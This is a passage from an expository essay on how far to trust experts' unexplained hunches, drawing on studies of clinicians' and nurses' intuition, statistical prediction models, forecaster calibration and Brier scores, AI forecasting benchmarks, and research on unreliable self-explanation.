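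A later review, *Gut feeling for the diagnosis of cancer in general practice* (2023), estimated that doctors have the feeling for 40% of patients with cancer and 15% of patients without it. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.7, roughly a tenth of the figure from Flanders. Researchers asked about gut feelings in different ways across the studies, so the comparison is rough. But family doctors also seem to feel uneasy about adults much more often, which makes the feeling less selective. In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (2022), 155 Spanish doctors had a sense of alarm in 22% of consultations, whereas the Flemish doctors had a gut feeling about only 3% of the children they saw.

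Experience may matter more here than it did with children. In a Dutch study that Friedemann Smith and colleagues review, 43% of the patients referred on a gut feeling by doctors with more than 15 years' experience turned out to have cancer within three months, compared with 26% for less experienced doctors. Doctors also said that knowing the patient helped them notice a change in color or in the way the patient walked through the door.

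The specialists who receive these referrals face the grant-maker's problem of deciding what to do about a colleague's unexplained worry. Some family doctors told interviewers that specialists had turned down patients who later proved to have cancer, and some had started leaving their gut feelings out of referral letters. Doctors would remember such cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often the specialists were wrong. *GPs’ use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk* (Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a cancer pathway in Oxfordshire that accepts a family doctor's gut feeling as a reason for referral. The feeling gets the patient tests rather than treatment, which is about as much as a likelihood ratio of 2.7 can justify. Researchers at the University of Oxford reported in 2025 that the pathway helps to find cancers that are hard to diagnose but also turns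 up many incidental findings, which put extra pressure on health services.

### Nurses who are worried

Hospital nurses have better conditions for learning because they watch the same patients for hours and soon find out who got worse. A 2015 review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found that nurses often described being worried before a patient's vital signs changed. All of its evidence was retrospective, though, and nurses who know that a patient collapsed can easily overestimate how worried they were beforehand.

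Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, avoided this problem by having nurses record their worry during their shifts. Nurses on four hospital wards scored each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of the shift and again whenever their opinion changed. A score of 2 or more meant they thought the patient was getting worse. The study covered more than 31,000 patient-shifts. Three reviewers who didn't know the scores read the records for 492 possible deteriorations that the nurses had flagged. In 77% of these cases, at least two reviewers agreed that the patient had been deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's visit.

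The researchers also checked how often patients went to intensive care within 24 hours. The usual risk was 0.15% per day. A worry score of 4, the highest on the scale, had a likelihood ratio of about 40, higher than for the Flemish doctors, but this raised the risk to only 5.8%. So a nurse who says "this patient is getting worse and someone should come" is usually right, but even when she gives the highest score, the patient usually doesn't go to intensive care within a day. The doctor on the phone needs to know which outcome she is predicting before deciding how far to trust her.

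Both figures have limits. The reviewers looked only at cases the nurses had flagged, so the 77% doesn't account for patients whose decline the nurses missed. Nurses who gave a score of 4 nearly always called a doctor or another senior clinician, who might then have prevented a transfer to intensive care or ordered one. The nurses also based their scores on everything they knew, including the vital signs, so we can't tell how much of their success came from intuition.

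*Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,634 emergency calls to a hospital's rapid response team, which comes to the bedside when a patient may be deteriorating. Nurses made 27% of these calls out of worry alone, with no vital sign past the threshold for calling. Of those patients, 40% went to intensive care, compared with 50% of patients whose vital signs alone triggered the call. Gentil and colleagues think the lower figure may mean that worried nurses got help earlier. It may also mean that their patients were less ill, and we can't tell which from a study of past records. Either way, 40% is high enough that the team should come when a nurse can say only that she's worried.

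### Clinicians against formulas

These studies compare having a hunch with having none. A harder test is whether clinicians can beat a formula. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians with formulas on questions such as how students would do in training or whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in essentially every study, even though many of the formulas were far from the best possible and the clinicians sometimes had extra information. Meehl scored only one study in the clinicians' favor, and it turned out to contain a statistical error and should have counted as a tie.

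*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison between clinicians and formulas with 136 studies of human health and behavior. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties, so clinicians didn't usually lose. But a tie still favors the formula, which is cheaper and easier to check. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas.

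Such formulas need data on past outcomes, which the grant-maker may not have. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found a way to improve on an expert without such data. He used the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, each made up of 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. About half the patients had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, who had not met the patients, had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

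For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that weighted the 11 scores to match that psychologist's own ratings as closely as possible. The equation contained no information about the true diagnoses, so it only imitated the psychologist. When he compared both with the diagnoses, the equation was more accurate for 25 of the 29 psychologists. The equations were still more accurate 72% of the time when he fitted them on a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, so their advantage didn't come from being fitted and tested on the same patients.

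The gain was small. On a scale from 0 (no relationship with the diagnosis) to 1 (a perfect relationship), the methods scored as follows.

| Method | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Best single psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula that adds three scores and subtracts two | 0.44 |

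### Why an imitation can beat the original

Suppose a psychologist rates the same profile 7 on Monday and 5 on Friday because he is tired. The patient hasn't changed, so the difference can only make his ratings less accurate. A model of his ratings gives the profile a 6 on both days. Averaging many people's ratings also cancels these random errors, which is why the average of all 29 raters did well and why modeling that average didn't improve it further.

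The model also loses something, because a psychologist may notice a meaningful combination of scores that a weighted sum can't represent. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

Psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Here Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ is how well the model predicts the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. C is the correlation between their errors, so it measures any valid insight the model misses.

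For the typical psychologist, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77, G was 0.68 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's inconsistency reduces that to 77% of its value, a loss of about 0.07. He did see things in the profiles that his model didn't capture, but they added back only about 0.05.

Consistency may be only part of the explanation. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that weighted sums could beat human judges even when he chose the weights at random, as long as each score counted in the right direction. A simple sum seems to be a good way to combine this kind of evidence, and the exact weights seem to matter little. If so, experts contribute most by knowing what to look at and whether it is a good or a bad sign.

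### Modeling the researcher instead of deferring to him

The grant-maker could try this with the senior researcher. She would pick perhaps five features that she can score for any proposal, such as whether the necessary data exist and whether the team has finished a project before. She would then ask him to rate the chance of failure for about 60 old proposals, fit a weighted sum of the features to his ratings, and apply it to the new proposal. This method suits an expert who can't explain his judgments, because it requires only ratings from him.

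She shouldn't try it with only a few proposals. When Goldberg fitted his 11-score models to just 33 profiles from one clinic, they beat the psychologists only 62% of the time, and the average gain nearly vanished. The model would also copy any mistake the researcher makes consistently. If he always marks down applicants whose jargon he dislikes, so will the model. But if she has scored the proposals for jargon, she can see how much weight he gives it and set that weight to zero, which she can't do with a hunch over the phone.

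A model of him can predict what he would usually think of such a proposal, but he may usually be wrong, so she still needs evidence about outcomes.

### When the expert knows something the formula doesn't

Clinicians can fairly reply that Goldberg's psychologists had only the 11 scores, while a doctor who meets the patient can see and hear much more. Meehl himself gave the standard example, in which a formula may correctly predict that a certain professor goes to the movies on Friday nights, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it.

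The reply works in some settings. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of emergency patients in which clinicians' overall impressions predicted critical illness better than a standard score calculated from a few vital signs. Given one patient who became critically ill and one who didn't, the clinicians would have rated the first as the greater risk about 81% of the time, and the score would have done so about 73% of the time. That score leaves out a lot that anyone can see. In their own data on 4,581 hospital patients, Sebat and colleagues found that eight bedside observations, including cold skin, labored breathing and jaundice, predicted death within a day better than another widely used score. They tested their model on the same patients they fitted it to, so its advantage is probably exaggerated.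 But the result suggests that some of what clinicians sense at the bedside can go into a better formula.

Hospitals can also add a nurse's worry to a formula without asking her to explain it. Worried nurses check on a patient more often, and each check leaves a record. In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on about 63,000 intensive care admissions, trying to predict 12 hours ahead which patients would die or suffer cardiac arrest.

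| Information used | Share of alarms that were right | Share of bad outcomes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Vital-sign score | 12% | 24% |
| How often nurses recorded observations | 19% | 23% |
| Both | 26% | 28% |

Part of the improvement over the vital-sign score may come from the statistical fitting, since that score used fixed rules. Frequent checks may also reflect a doctor's orders rather than a nurse's unease. Still, the two kinds of information together did better than either alone. CONCERN, a warning system that uses nurses' charting patterns in this way, was tested in a randomized trial at several hospitals. Wan and colleagues report that the risk of death was 35.6% lower in units that used it, although the training and the visual display may have contributed.

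Extra information doesn't always help. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview. An interviewer learns many vivid facts about a person, most of which have little to do with the outcome.

Whether an expert should overrule a formula depends on the cases where they disagree. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 70 right. An expert reverses 20 of them and is right about nine. He has fixed nine wrong predictions but spoiled 11 correct ones, so the total falls to 68. If he had reversed only the four cases where he knew of something like a broken leg, and been right about three, the total would have risen to 72. This count assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a serious illness is much worse than an unnecessary second look, a doctor can be right to send a child for one despite a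 reassuring examination, even if 22 out of 23 such children turn out to be well.

Suppose the grant-maker's model implies that the researcher would usually give such a proposal a 60% chance of failing, but he says 90%. She should ask what he knows about this project that isn't among her five features. If he replies that the lead applicant is about to take another job, he has found a broken leg, and she can check it. If he has no answer but has seen more than she scored, perhaps by spending a day with the team, he may have picked up something real, as a nurse does at the bedside. If he has no answer and has only read the same proposal, he is closer to the position of Goldberg's psychologists, and she should give most weight to the 60%.

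## Check the record: what forecasters show about confidence and accuracy

The best evidence about an expert's hunches is his track record, meaning his past judgments whose outcomes we know. If the senior researcher put a probability on each project he judged, the grant-maker can compare those probabilities with the results in an afternoon. If he didn't, she can still learn a good deal from people who did.

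### How to score a probability

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. To calculate it, you count each claim as 1 if it came true and 0 if it didn't, subtract that number from the stated probability, and square the result. A person's score is the average of these squares over all their claims, so lower is better.

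| Stated chance of failure | Penalty if the project fails | Penalty if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Under this rule, a forecaster who exaggerates his confidence should expect a higher penalty. If he thinks the chance of failure is 70%, he should expect an average penalty of 0.21 if he says 70% and 0.25 if he says 90%.

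We can now score Ana, who gave all 100 projects a 40% chance of failing, and Ben, who said 90% for half of them and 60% for the rest. Ana's Brier score is 0.24. Ben's is 0.295, which is worse even than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time. To see why he is still the more useful adviser, we have to split the score:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

- Uncertainty depends only on the projects. If a share f of them fail, it is f × (1 − f), which here is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
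- Calibration error is the squared gap between what the adviser said and what happened, averaged over the projects. Ben's 90% should have been 70% and his 60% should have been 10%, so his is (0.04 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.145.
- Discrimination is the squared distance between the failure rate in each of the adviser's groups and the overall rate, averaged in the same way. Ben's groups failed at 70% and 10%, each 0.3 away from 40%, which gives 0.09.

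| | Ana | Ben | Ben, with his numbers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.295 | 0.15 |

Correcting Ben's numbers brings his score down to 0.15, while no correction would help Ana. (The grant-maker should check the correction on new projects, since she worked it out from these ones.)

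### Rain and pneumonia

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. The US National Weather Service has given the public a probability of rain since 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed the results of probability forecasting programs and concluded that forecasters' probabilities were reliable. The forecasters arrived at these probabilities by personal judgment, not by formula.

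Doctors in an outpatient clinic did much worse with pneumonia. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981) compared the probabilities that doctors gave with what their patients turned out to have. The doctors greatly overestimated the chance of pneumonia and were usually wrong even when highly confident. But they did respond to how strongly the presence or absence of each symptom counted as evidence. So they were a little like Ben. A colleague who knew about the bias could have lowered their numbers and still used them to decide whom to examine first.

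Feedback is the most likely explanation for the difference. A weather forecaster writes down a probability and, whatever he predicted, finds out by the next evening whether it rained. A doctor usually doesn't write down a probability. He also decides who gets an X-ray, and Christensen-Szalanski found in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that doctors ordered one more often for patients they already thought likely to have pneumonia. As a result, they learned less about the patients they thought unlikely to have it. If a doctor treats a patient without an X-ray, the patient will probably recover whether he had pneumonia or only a bad cough, and the treatment will seem to have worked either way.

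Feedback may not fully explain the difference between forecasters and doctors. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than suspecting one that isn't there, so some doctors may have overstated the probability out of caution. Forecasters also have good records of how often it rains in their city in March. Still, the researcher's situation looks more like the doctors', because he seldom writes down a probability and his own verdict may determine whether anyone ever tests it.

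### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 of these experts. Their forecasts were barely more accurate than those of "dart-throwing chimps", according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). The experts had long experience, but they rarely got clear, prompt feedback on whether their predictions were right.

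Political expertise does have some value in forecasting. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018) found very good calibration and discrimination in about 2,000 forecasts from intelligence reports. If anything, the analysts were underconfident. Shanteau, by contrast, had listed intelligence analysts among the professions that perform poorly.

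Tetlock then helped run the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, between 2010 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions that would resolve in anywhere from weeks to about a year. The project randomly assigned some of them to receive training in probability, which covered how to use the frequency of similar past events and how to avoid overconfidence. It also randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams of about 15. After each year, the project put the best performers in teams together and called them superforecasters.

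Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, estimated how much each of these features helped. They measured accuracy in standard deviations (the typical spread among forecasters on the same question). They also counted the words in people's explanations.

| Feature | Gain in accuracy | Extra words per explanation |
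|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.09 | 16 |
| Working in a team | 0.18 | 9 |
| Being a superforecaster | 0.23 | 26 |
| Knowing that one's explanations would be graded | 0.04 | 21 |

These estimates come only from people who explained at least ten forecasts in a year. In the first year, only 14 of the untrained people working alone did that, so the original random assignment doesn't fully rule out other differences between the groups being compared.

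The superforecasters matter most to the question of deference because they kept their lead. If their lead had been luck, they would have fallen back to average the following year. Instead they scored 0.45, 0.38 and 0.39 standard deviations above average in the next three years, while ordinary trained teams scored between 0.13 and 0.21. Part of that lead came from having one another as teammates, but this kind of judgment is a lasting skill, and a year of scored forecasts is enough to find many of the people who have it.

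### Do people who explain themselves better forecast better?

If good forecasters reliably gave good explanations, the researcher's lack of one would count heavily against him. Karvetski and colleagues tested this by having software rate forecasters' written explanations. One question in 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. The second forecaster was using a comparison class, a set of similar cases that shows how often such things happen.

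The researchers studied the Good Judgment forecasters and 485 people whom IARPA had hired through the website Mechanical Turk. These are the correlations between features of a person's explanations and that person's accuracy.

| Feature of the explanations | Mechanical Turk workers | Good Judgment forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Use of comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weighing of considerations that conflict | 0.20 | 0.28 |
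| Tentative words such as "perhaps" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Better forecasters explained themselves somewhat differently, with more references to history and more "howevers". Among the Mechanical Turk workers, giving more reasons for the same side predicted accuracy about as weakly as the length of the explanation did.

But these correlations are small. Suppose the grant-maker knows only which of two forecasters uses comparison classes more. With a correlation of 0.32, choosing that one would get her the better forecaster about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An explanation is therefore useful when a forecaster has no record, but it matters very little once there is a long one.

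Grading forecasters on their explanations didn't make them much more accurate either. Those who knew that someone would judge how well they followed the project's guidelines wrote 21 more words per forecast but were only 0.04 standard deviations more accurate. Requiring experts to defend their judgments may improve their defenses while hardly improving their accuracy.

Forecasters' reports of their own methods were also unreliable. In the fourth year, Good Judgment forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. These ticks had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 when software looked for comparison classes in what they had written. If the grant-maker wants to know whether the researcher thought about similar projects, she should ask him to name them.

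Everyone in the data wrote explanations for their forecasts, so the research doesn't establish whether experts who can't explain their forecasts are less accurate than those who can. It does show, at least for world events over a few months, that fluent reasons are not a good substitute for a track record.

### How much record is enough

Suppose the researcher has made ten claims at 90% and seven of them came true. That sounds bad, but he could have been unlucky. If each claim independently has a probability p of being right, the chance that exactly k out of n come true is

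C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k claims from n. Adding this up for every k from 0 to 7 gives the chance of doing that badly or worse. The table does the same for shorter and longer records, and compares a calibrated person with someone whose nineties come true only 70% of the time.

| Claims made at 90% | Result | Probability if right 90% of the time | Probability if right 70% of the time |
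|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | At most 2 come true | 27% | 66% |
| 10 | At most 7 come true | 7% | 62% |
| 30 | At most 23 come true | 3% | 84% |

With ten claims, then, a result this poor would be unusual for a calibrated person but ordinary for an overconfident one. To update her opinion, she should use the probability of the exact result. A calibrated person would get exactly seven out of ten 5.7% of the time and an overconfident one 26.7% of the time, a likelihood ratio of a little under five. If she had thought the two equally likely, she should now be about 82% sure that he is overconfident.

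Thirty claims are usually enough to distinguish someone who is right 90% of the time from someone who is right 70% of the time, but smaller differences take more claims to detect. Someone who is right 80% of the time would still get at least 24 of the 30 right about three times in five.

The calculation assumes that the claims are independent. If the researcher predicted that ten projects would fail because he thinks one popular method will never work, his ten predictions are closer to one. Some outcomes are also easier to predict than others, so she should compare his score with that of someone who always states the base rate.

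Tournaments get around these problems by asking everyone many varied questions. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that nearly all tournaments have 30 or more questions because they need that many to identify the best forecasters, and that hardly anyone can spend ten hours on each. A tournament record therefore mostly measures fairly quick judgment, and may understate the ability of a researcher who has thought about one problem for years.

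Most experts have far fewer than ten resolved claims. If the researcher has made three claims with 90% confidence and all came true, that record is only about twice as likely from a calibrated person (73%) as from someone whose claims come true 70% of the time (34%). One mistake on a claim made with 99% confidence would be more informative than those three successes, because a calibrated person is wrong on one such claim in a hundred, while someone who is right on 90% of them is wrong ten times as often.

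With so few of his claims to judge by, she should start from how often similar researchers are right. Suppose she thinks that researchers who say 90% are typically right 70% of the time. She can count that as ten imaginary claims, seven of them correct, and add his real ones. If he has been right three times out of three, the total is ten out of 13, or 77%. If he later reaches 27 out of 30, the total becomes 34 out of 40, or 85%, and depends mostly on his own record. Ten is a guess, and she should use a larger number if researchers' accuracy at this confidence level varies little and a smaller one if it varies a lot.

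She can also add to his record by showing him 30 old proposals whose outcomes he doesn't know, with the names removed, and asking for a probability on each. Or she could ask what he expects from projects that will report in the next few months, much as the Glasgow physicists judged their Russian visitor by his small predictions. This only helps if the small predictions draw on the same skill as the big one. A researcher might be excellent at telling which experiments will work by spring and have no idea which lines of research will matter in 20 years. The same gap exists in tournaments on AI risk, between the questions that can be scored soon and the ones people care about.

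### Records that look better than they are

If the grant-maker asks the researcher how his past predictions turned out, he will tell her about the ones he remembers. Suppose he made 40 and half came true. If he remembers 12 of the successes and three of the failures, he will honestly report that he is right 80% of the time. His critics can make the opposite mistake just as honestly, which is one reason people argue over the records of forecasters like the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

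She can avoid this by deciding which claims count before she looks at the outcomes. She could take every referee report he wrote between two dates, or every prediction in a particular series of talks, and ask someone who doesn't know the outcomes to extract the claims. A list chosen by him or an opponent can show that he was once right or wrong about something, but not how often he is right.

Vague wording does similar damage. If he wrote that a project "could run into trouble", no outcome would have proved him wrong. "Likely" is a bit better, but if he called ten failures likely and seven happened, he looks perfectly calibrated if "likely" meant 70% and overconfident if it meant 90%. By now he may sincerely remember whichever meaning suits the result. The study of intelligence reports could score only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts it collected, and only after translating words such as "likely"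 into numbers. The very good calibration it found therefore applies to a little over half of those forecasts.

For new claims, the grant-maker can prevent this by asking for a probability, a date and a test. "This project will fail" should become something like "90% that the team will not have published a working version of the method by the end of next year". He may object that this isn't quite what he meant, which is useful for her to learn before she relies on him. They can then reword the claim until he agrees that the outcome would show whether he was right.

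### AI forecasters as a benchmark

Until recently, the grant-maker's alternative to an expert's hunch was a base rate or her own guess. Now she can also ask an AI system. In 2026, the best AI systems became about as good as the best human forecasters at short-term forecasts of public events.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The head-to-head score is zero when the teams do equally well and negative when the professionals do better.

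| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In spring the two teams answered 99 of the same questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between them ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so Metaculus couldn't tell which team was better. The people did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The gap was smaller in summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Individual professionals kept more of a lead over the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

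AI systems also did well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. An AI came third in the spring edition, behind two people, though Alexander (2026) warns in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a contest of about fifty questions involves a lot of luck. By September, AI systems held the top two places, as AFP reported the following month.

On another test, ForecastBench, forecasters score 50 if they answer 50% to every question and 100 if they are certain and right every time. Harford reports that the best AI forecasters scored 68.8, superforecasters 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells its superforecasters' forecasts, replied in *Not So Fast* that language models had not matched them in work for clients,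 though it admits that its sample is small.

These results also bear on how much of forecasting is tacit. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville writes that AI systems lack the knowledge of how things tend to go that people pick up by living, but he now gives judgment based on that knowledge less weight than he used to. He thinks people often use it in place of analysis that would take too long, while an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the scores at least show that a system working largely from written evidence can match people with years of practice on questions about public events.

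The grant-maker's question differs from those in the contests because little is public about whether a particular research team will succeed, and the researcher may know things that nobody has written down. The contests therefore don't show whether he or an AI would do better on her projects. She can find out with little effort by giving an AI forecaster the same documents and the same precisely worded question each time she asks him about a proposal, without telling either what the other said. She should use projects that are still running, because an AI may have read about the outcomes of old ones.

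Where a prediction market covers the question, its price is a benchmark that is even easier to obtain, and it is hard to beat. *The copier line* looked at 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, which shows them the market price before they answer. 442 of them scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none demonstrably beat it.

Once 30 or so projects have resolved, she can compare Brier scores. The researcher can be worth calling even if he forecasts less accurately than the AI. Suppose the AI scores 0.20 and he scores 0.22, but the average of their two probabilities scores 0.17. He must be noticing something that the AI misses, because otherwise mixing in his numbers wouldn't help. If the average scores no better than the AI alone, she has no reason to move her estimate when he says that a project just looks wrong to him.

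## Ask for the reasons, and know what asking can spoil

If the researcher's record is too short to settle the matter, the grant-maker has to learn what she can by questioning him. The obvious question is why he thinks the project will fail. People answer such questions easily, but often wrongly.

### Why the first explanation may be invented

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passersby in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain the choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone said it had not.

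An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier produced the same kind of mistake in people who had solved a real problem. They had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it. Fewer than a third ever mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. One subject, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also gave some people a useless hint before the useful one, and all of them said the useless one had helped.

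Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly lead someone to such a decision, rather than remembering how they decided. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and judge her on four qualities. The files differed in five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, so the experimenters could calculate how much each detail really affected the judgments. The readers then estimated how much each detail had affected their judgments. A second group, who had seen no file, guessed how such details would affect anyone's judgments.

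| Quality judged | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what had shaped their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but had almost no idea what had shaped their other judgments. In every case they gave much the same explanations as people who hadn't read the file. So if the researcher says the team is inexperienced and the schedule is tight, the grant-maker should ask herself whether anyone would have said that about a project they expected to fail. If so, he may be right, but his answer is no sign that he knows what led him to his judgment.

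People can even get cause and effect backwards. Students who watched a teacher act cold and intolerant disliked his accent and mannerisms much more than students who watched him act warmly. The first group insisted that his accent had made them dislike him. Similarly, a researcher who dislikes the applicants could sincerely blame their method.

These studies have limits. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong about themselves (though they were bad at guessing which ones those were), and they admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also asked their questions after people had made their judgments, and left open whether people would do better if interrupted partway through. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats their dispute with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon,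 who defended some kinds of verbal report, as typical of how polarized the subject became. According to Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, nobody had built a program of experiments on Nisbett and Wilson's paper, despite its fame.

People can give a false explanation for a good judgment or a worthless one. Maier's subjects were wrong about how they had found the solution, but they had tied the cords together. The shoppers were also wrong about the reasons for their preference, and the preference itself had no merit. So the grant-maker shouldn't mark the researcher down for a poor explanation.

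An invented reason can also be a good one. If he says that the data don't exist, and they don't, the project is in trouble whether or not that is what first made him doubtful. But if she checks and finds that the data do exist, he may stay at 90% because the data had little effect on his estimate. Before checking, she can ask him, "If they did have the data, what would your number be?" If he still says 90%, he has some other reason, and she should look for that one.

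### Ask about cases instead

Researchers who study experts at work have a better way of questioning them, called cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for working out which cues an expert uses without asking him for a theory of how he does it. In one of these, the critical decision method, the interviewer and the expert go over a single real incident several times. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases* (Islam, Weir and colleagues, 2015) used this method with ten specialists, in four steps.

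1. Choose an incident. The expert recalls one difficult case and tells the story from beginning to end.
2. Build a timeline. The interviewer goes back over the story, starting from the moment the expert became involved, and marks the points where something changed or he had to decide.
3. Probe each point. The interviewer asks for details, including what gut feelings the specialist had and how he knew things that suddenly occurred to him.
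4. Ask "what if". The interviewer changes one fact, such as which germ the patient had caught, and asks what the specialist would have done then.

The best-known success of such interviews comes from neonatal intensive care, where Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. According to Kahneman and Klein, the nurses at first couldn't describe how they knew, but questions about specific babies brought out cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training program for new nurses, which spread widely.

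In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) studied necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of premature babies that kills 20% to 40% of those who get it. Its early signs are slight, and most babies in intensive care show at least one of them at some point. Textbooks tended to list the signs without distinguishing early from late ones, and covered little beyond the baby's abdomen.

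Militello interviewed 19 nurses for up to two hours each. She asked each nurse for a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected the disease, then one in which her hunch had been wrong, and then one in which she had missed the disease. For each case, Militello drew a timeline and marked every point at which the nurse's view of the baby had changed, 117 points in all and nearly four per case. She listed the cues present at each point and how worried the nurse was, and from these she produced a set of rules that none of the textbooks contained.

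| What the nurse notices | What she does |
|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly or hidden blood in the stool | Starts to suspect the disease and watches for more |
| Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in color or more pauses in breathing | Usually tells a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that they can stop feeding the baby and examine it |
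| Any late bowel sign, such as a hard or discolored abdomen | Calls the doctor immediately |

One of the signs of infection on Militello's list is the "look of the baby", so the interviews didn't get everything into words. She also didn't test whether nurses who follow the rules catch the disease sooner. She was surprised that nurses with one to three years in intensive care gave much the same answers as those with ten. Perhaps two years is enough to learn the skill, or this kind of interview may be good at finding out what people know but poor at showing who uses it best. So the grant-maker should not treat a detailed interview as proof that the researcher is good.

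The method is still in use. Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training*, used 14 such interviews to build exercises in spotting sepsis, and *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* (2026) applied the method to a course for nursing students.

### A minute's instruction in sexing chicks

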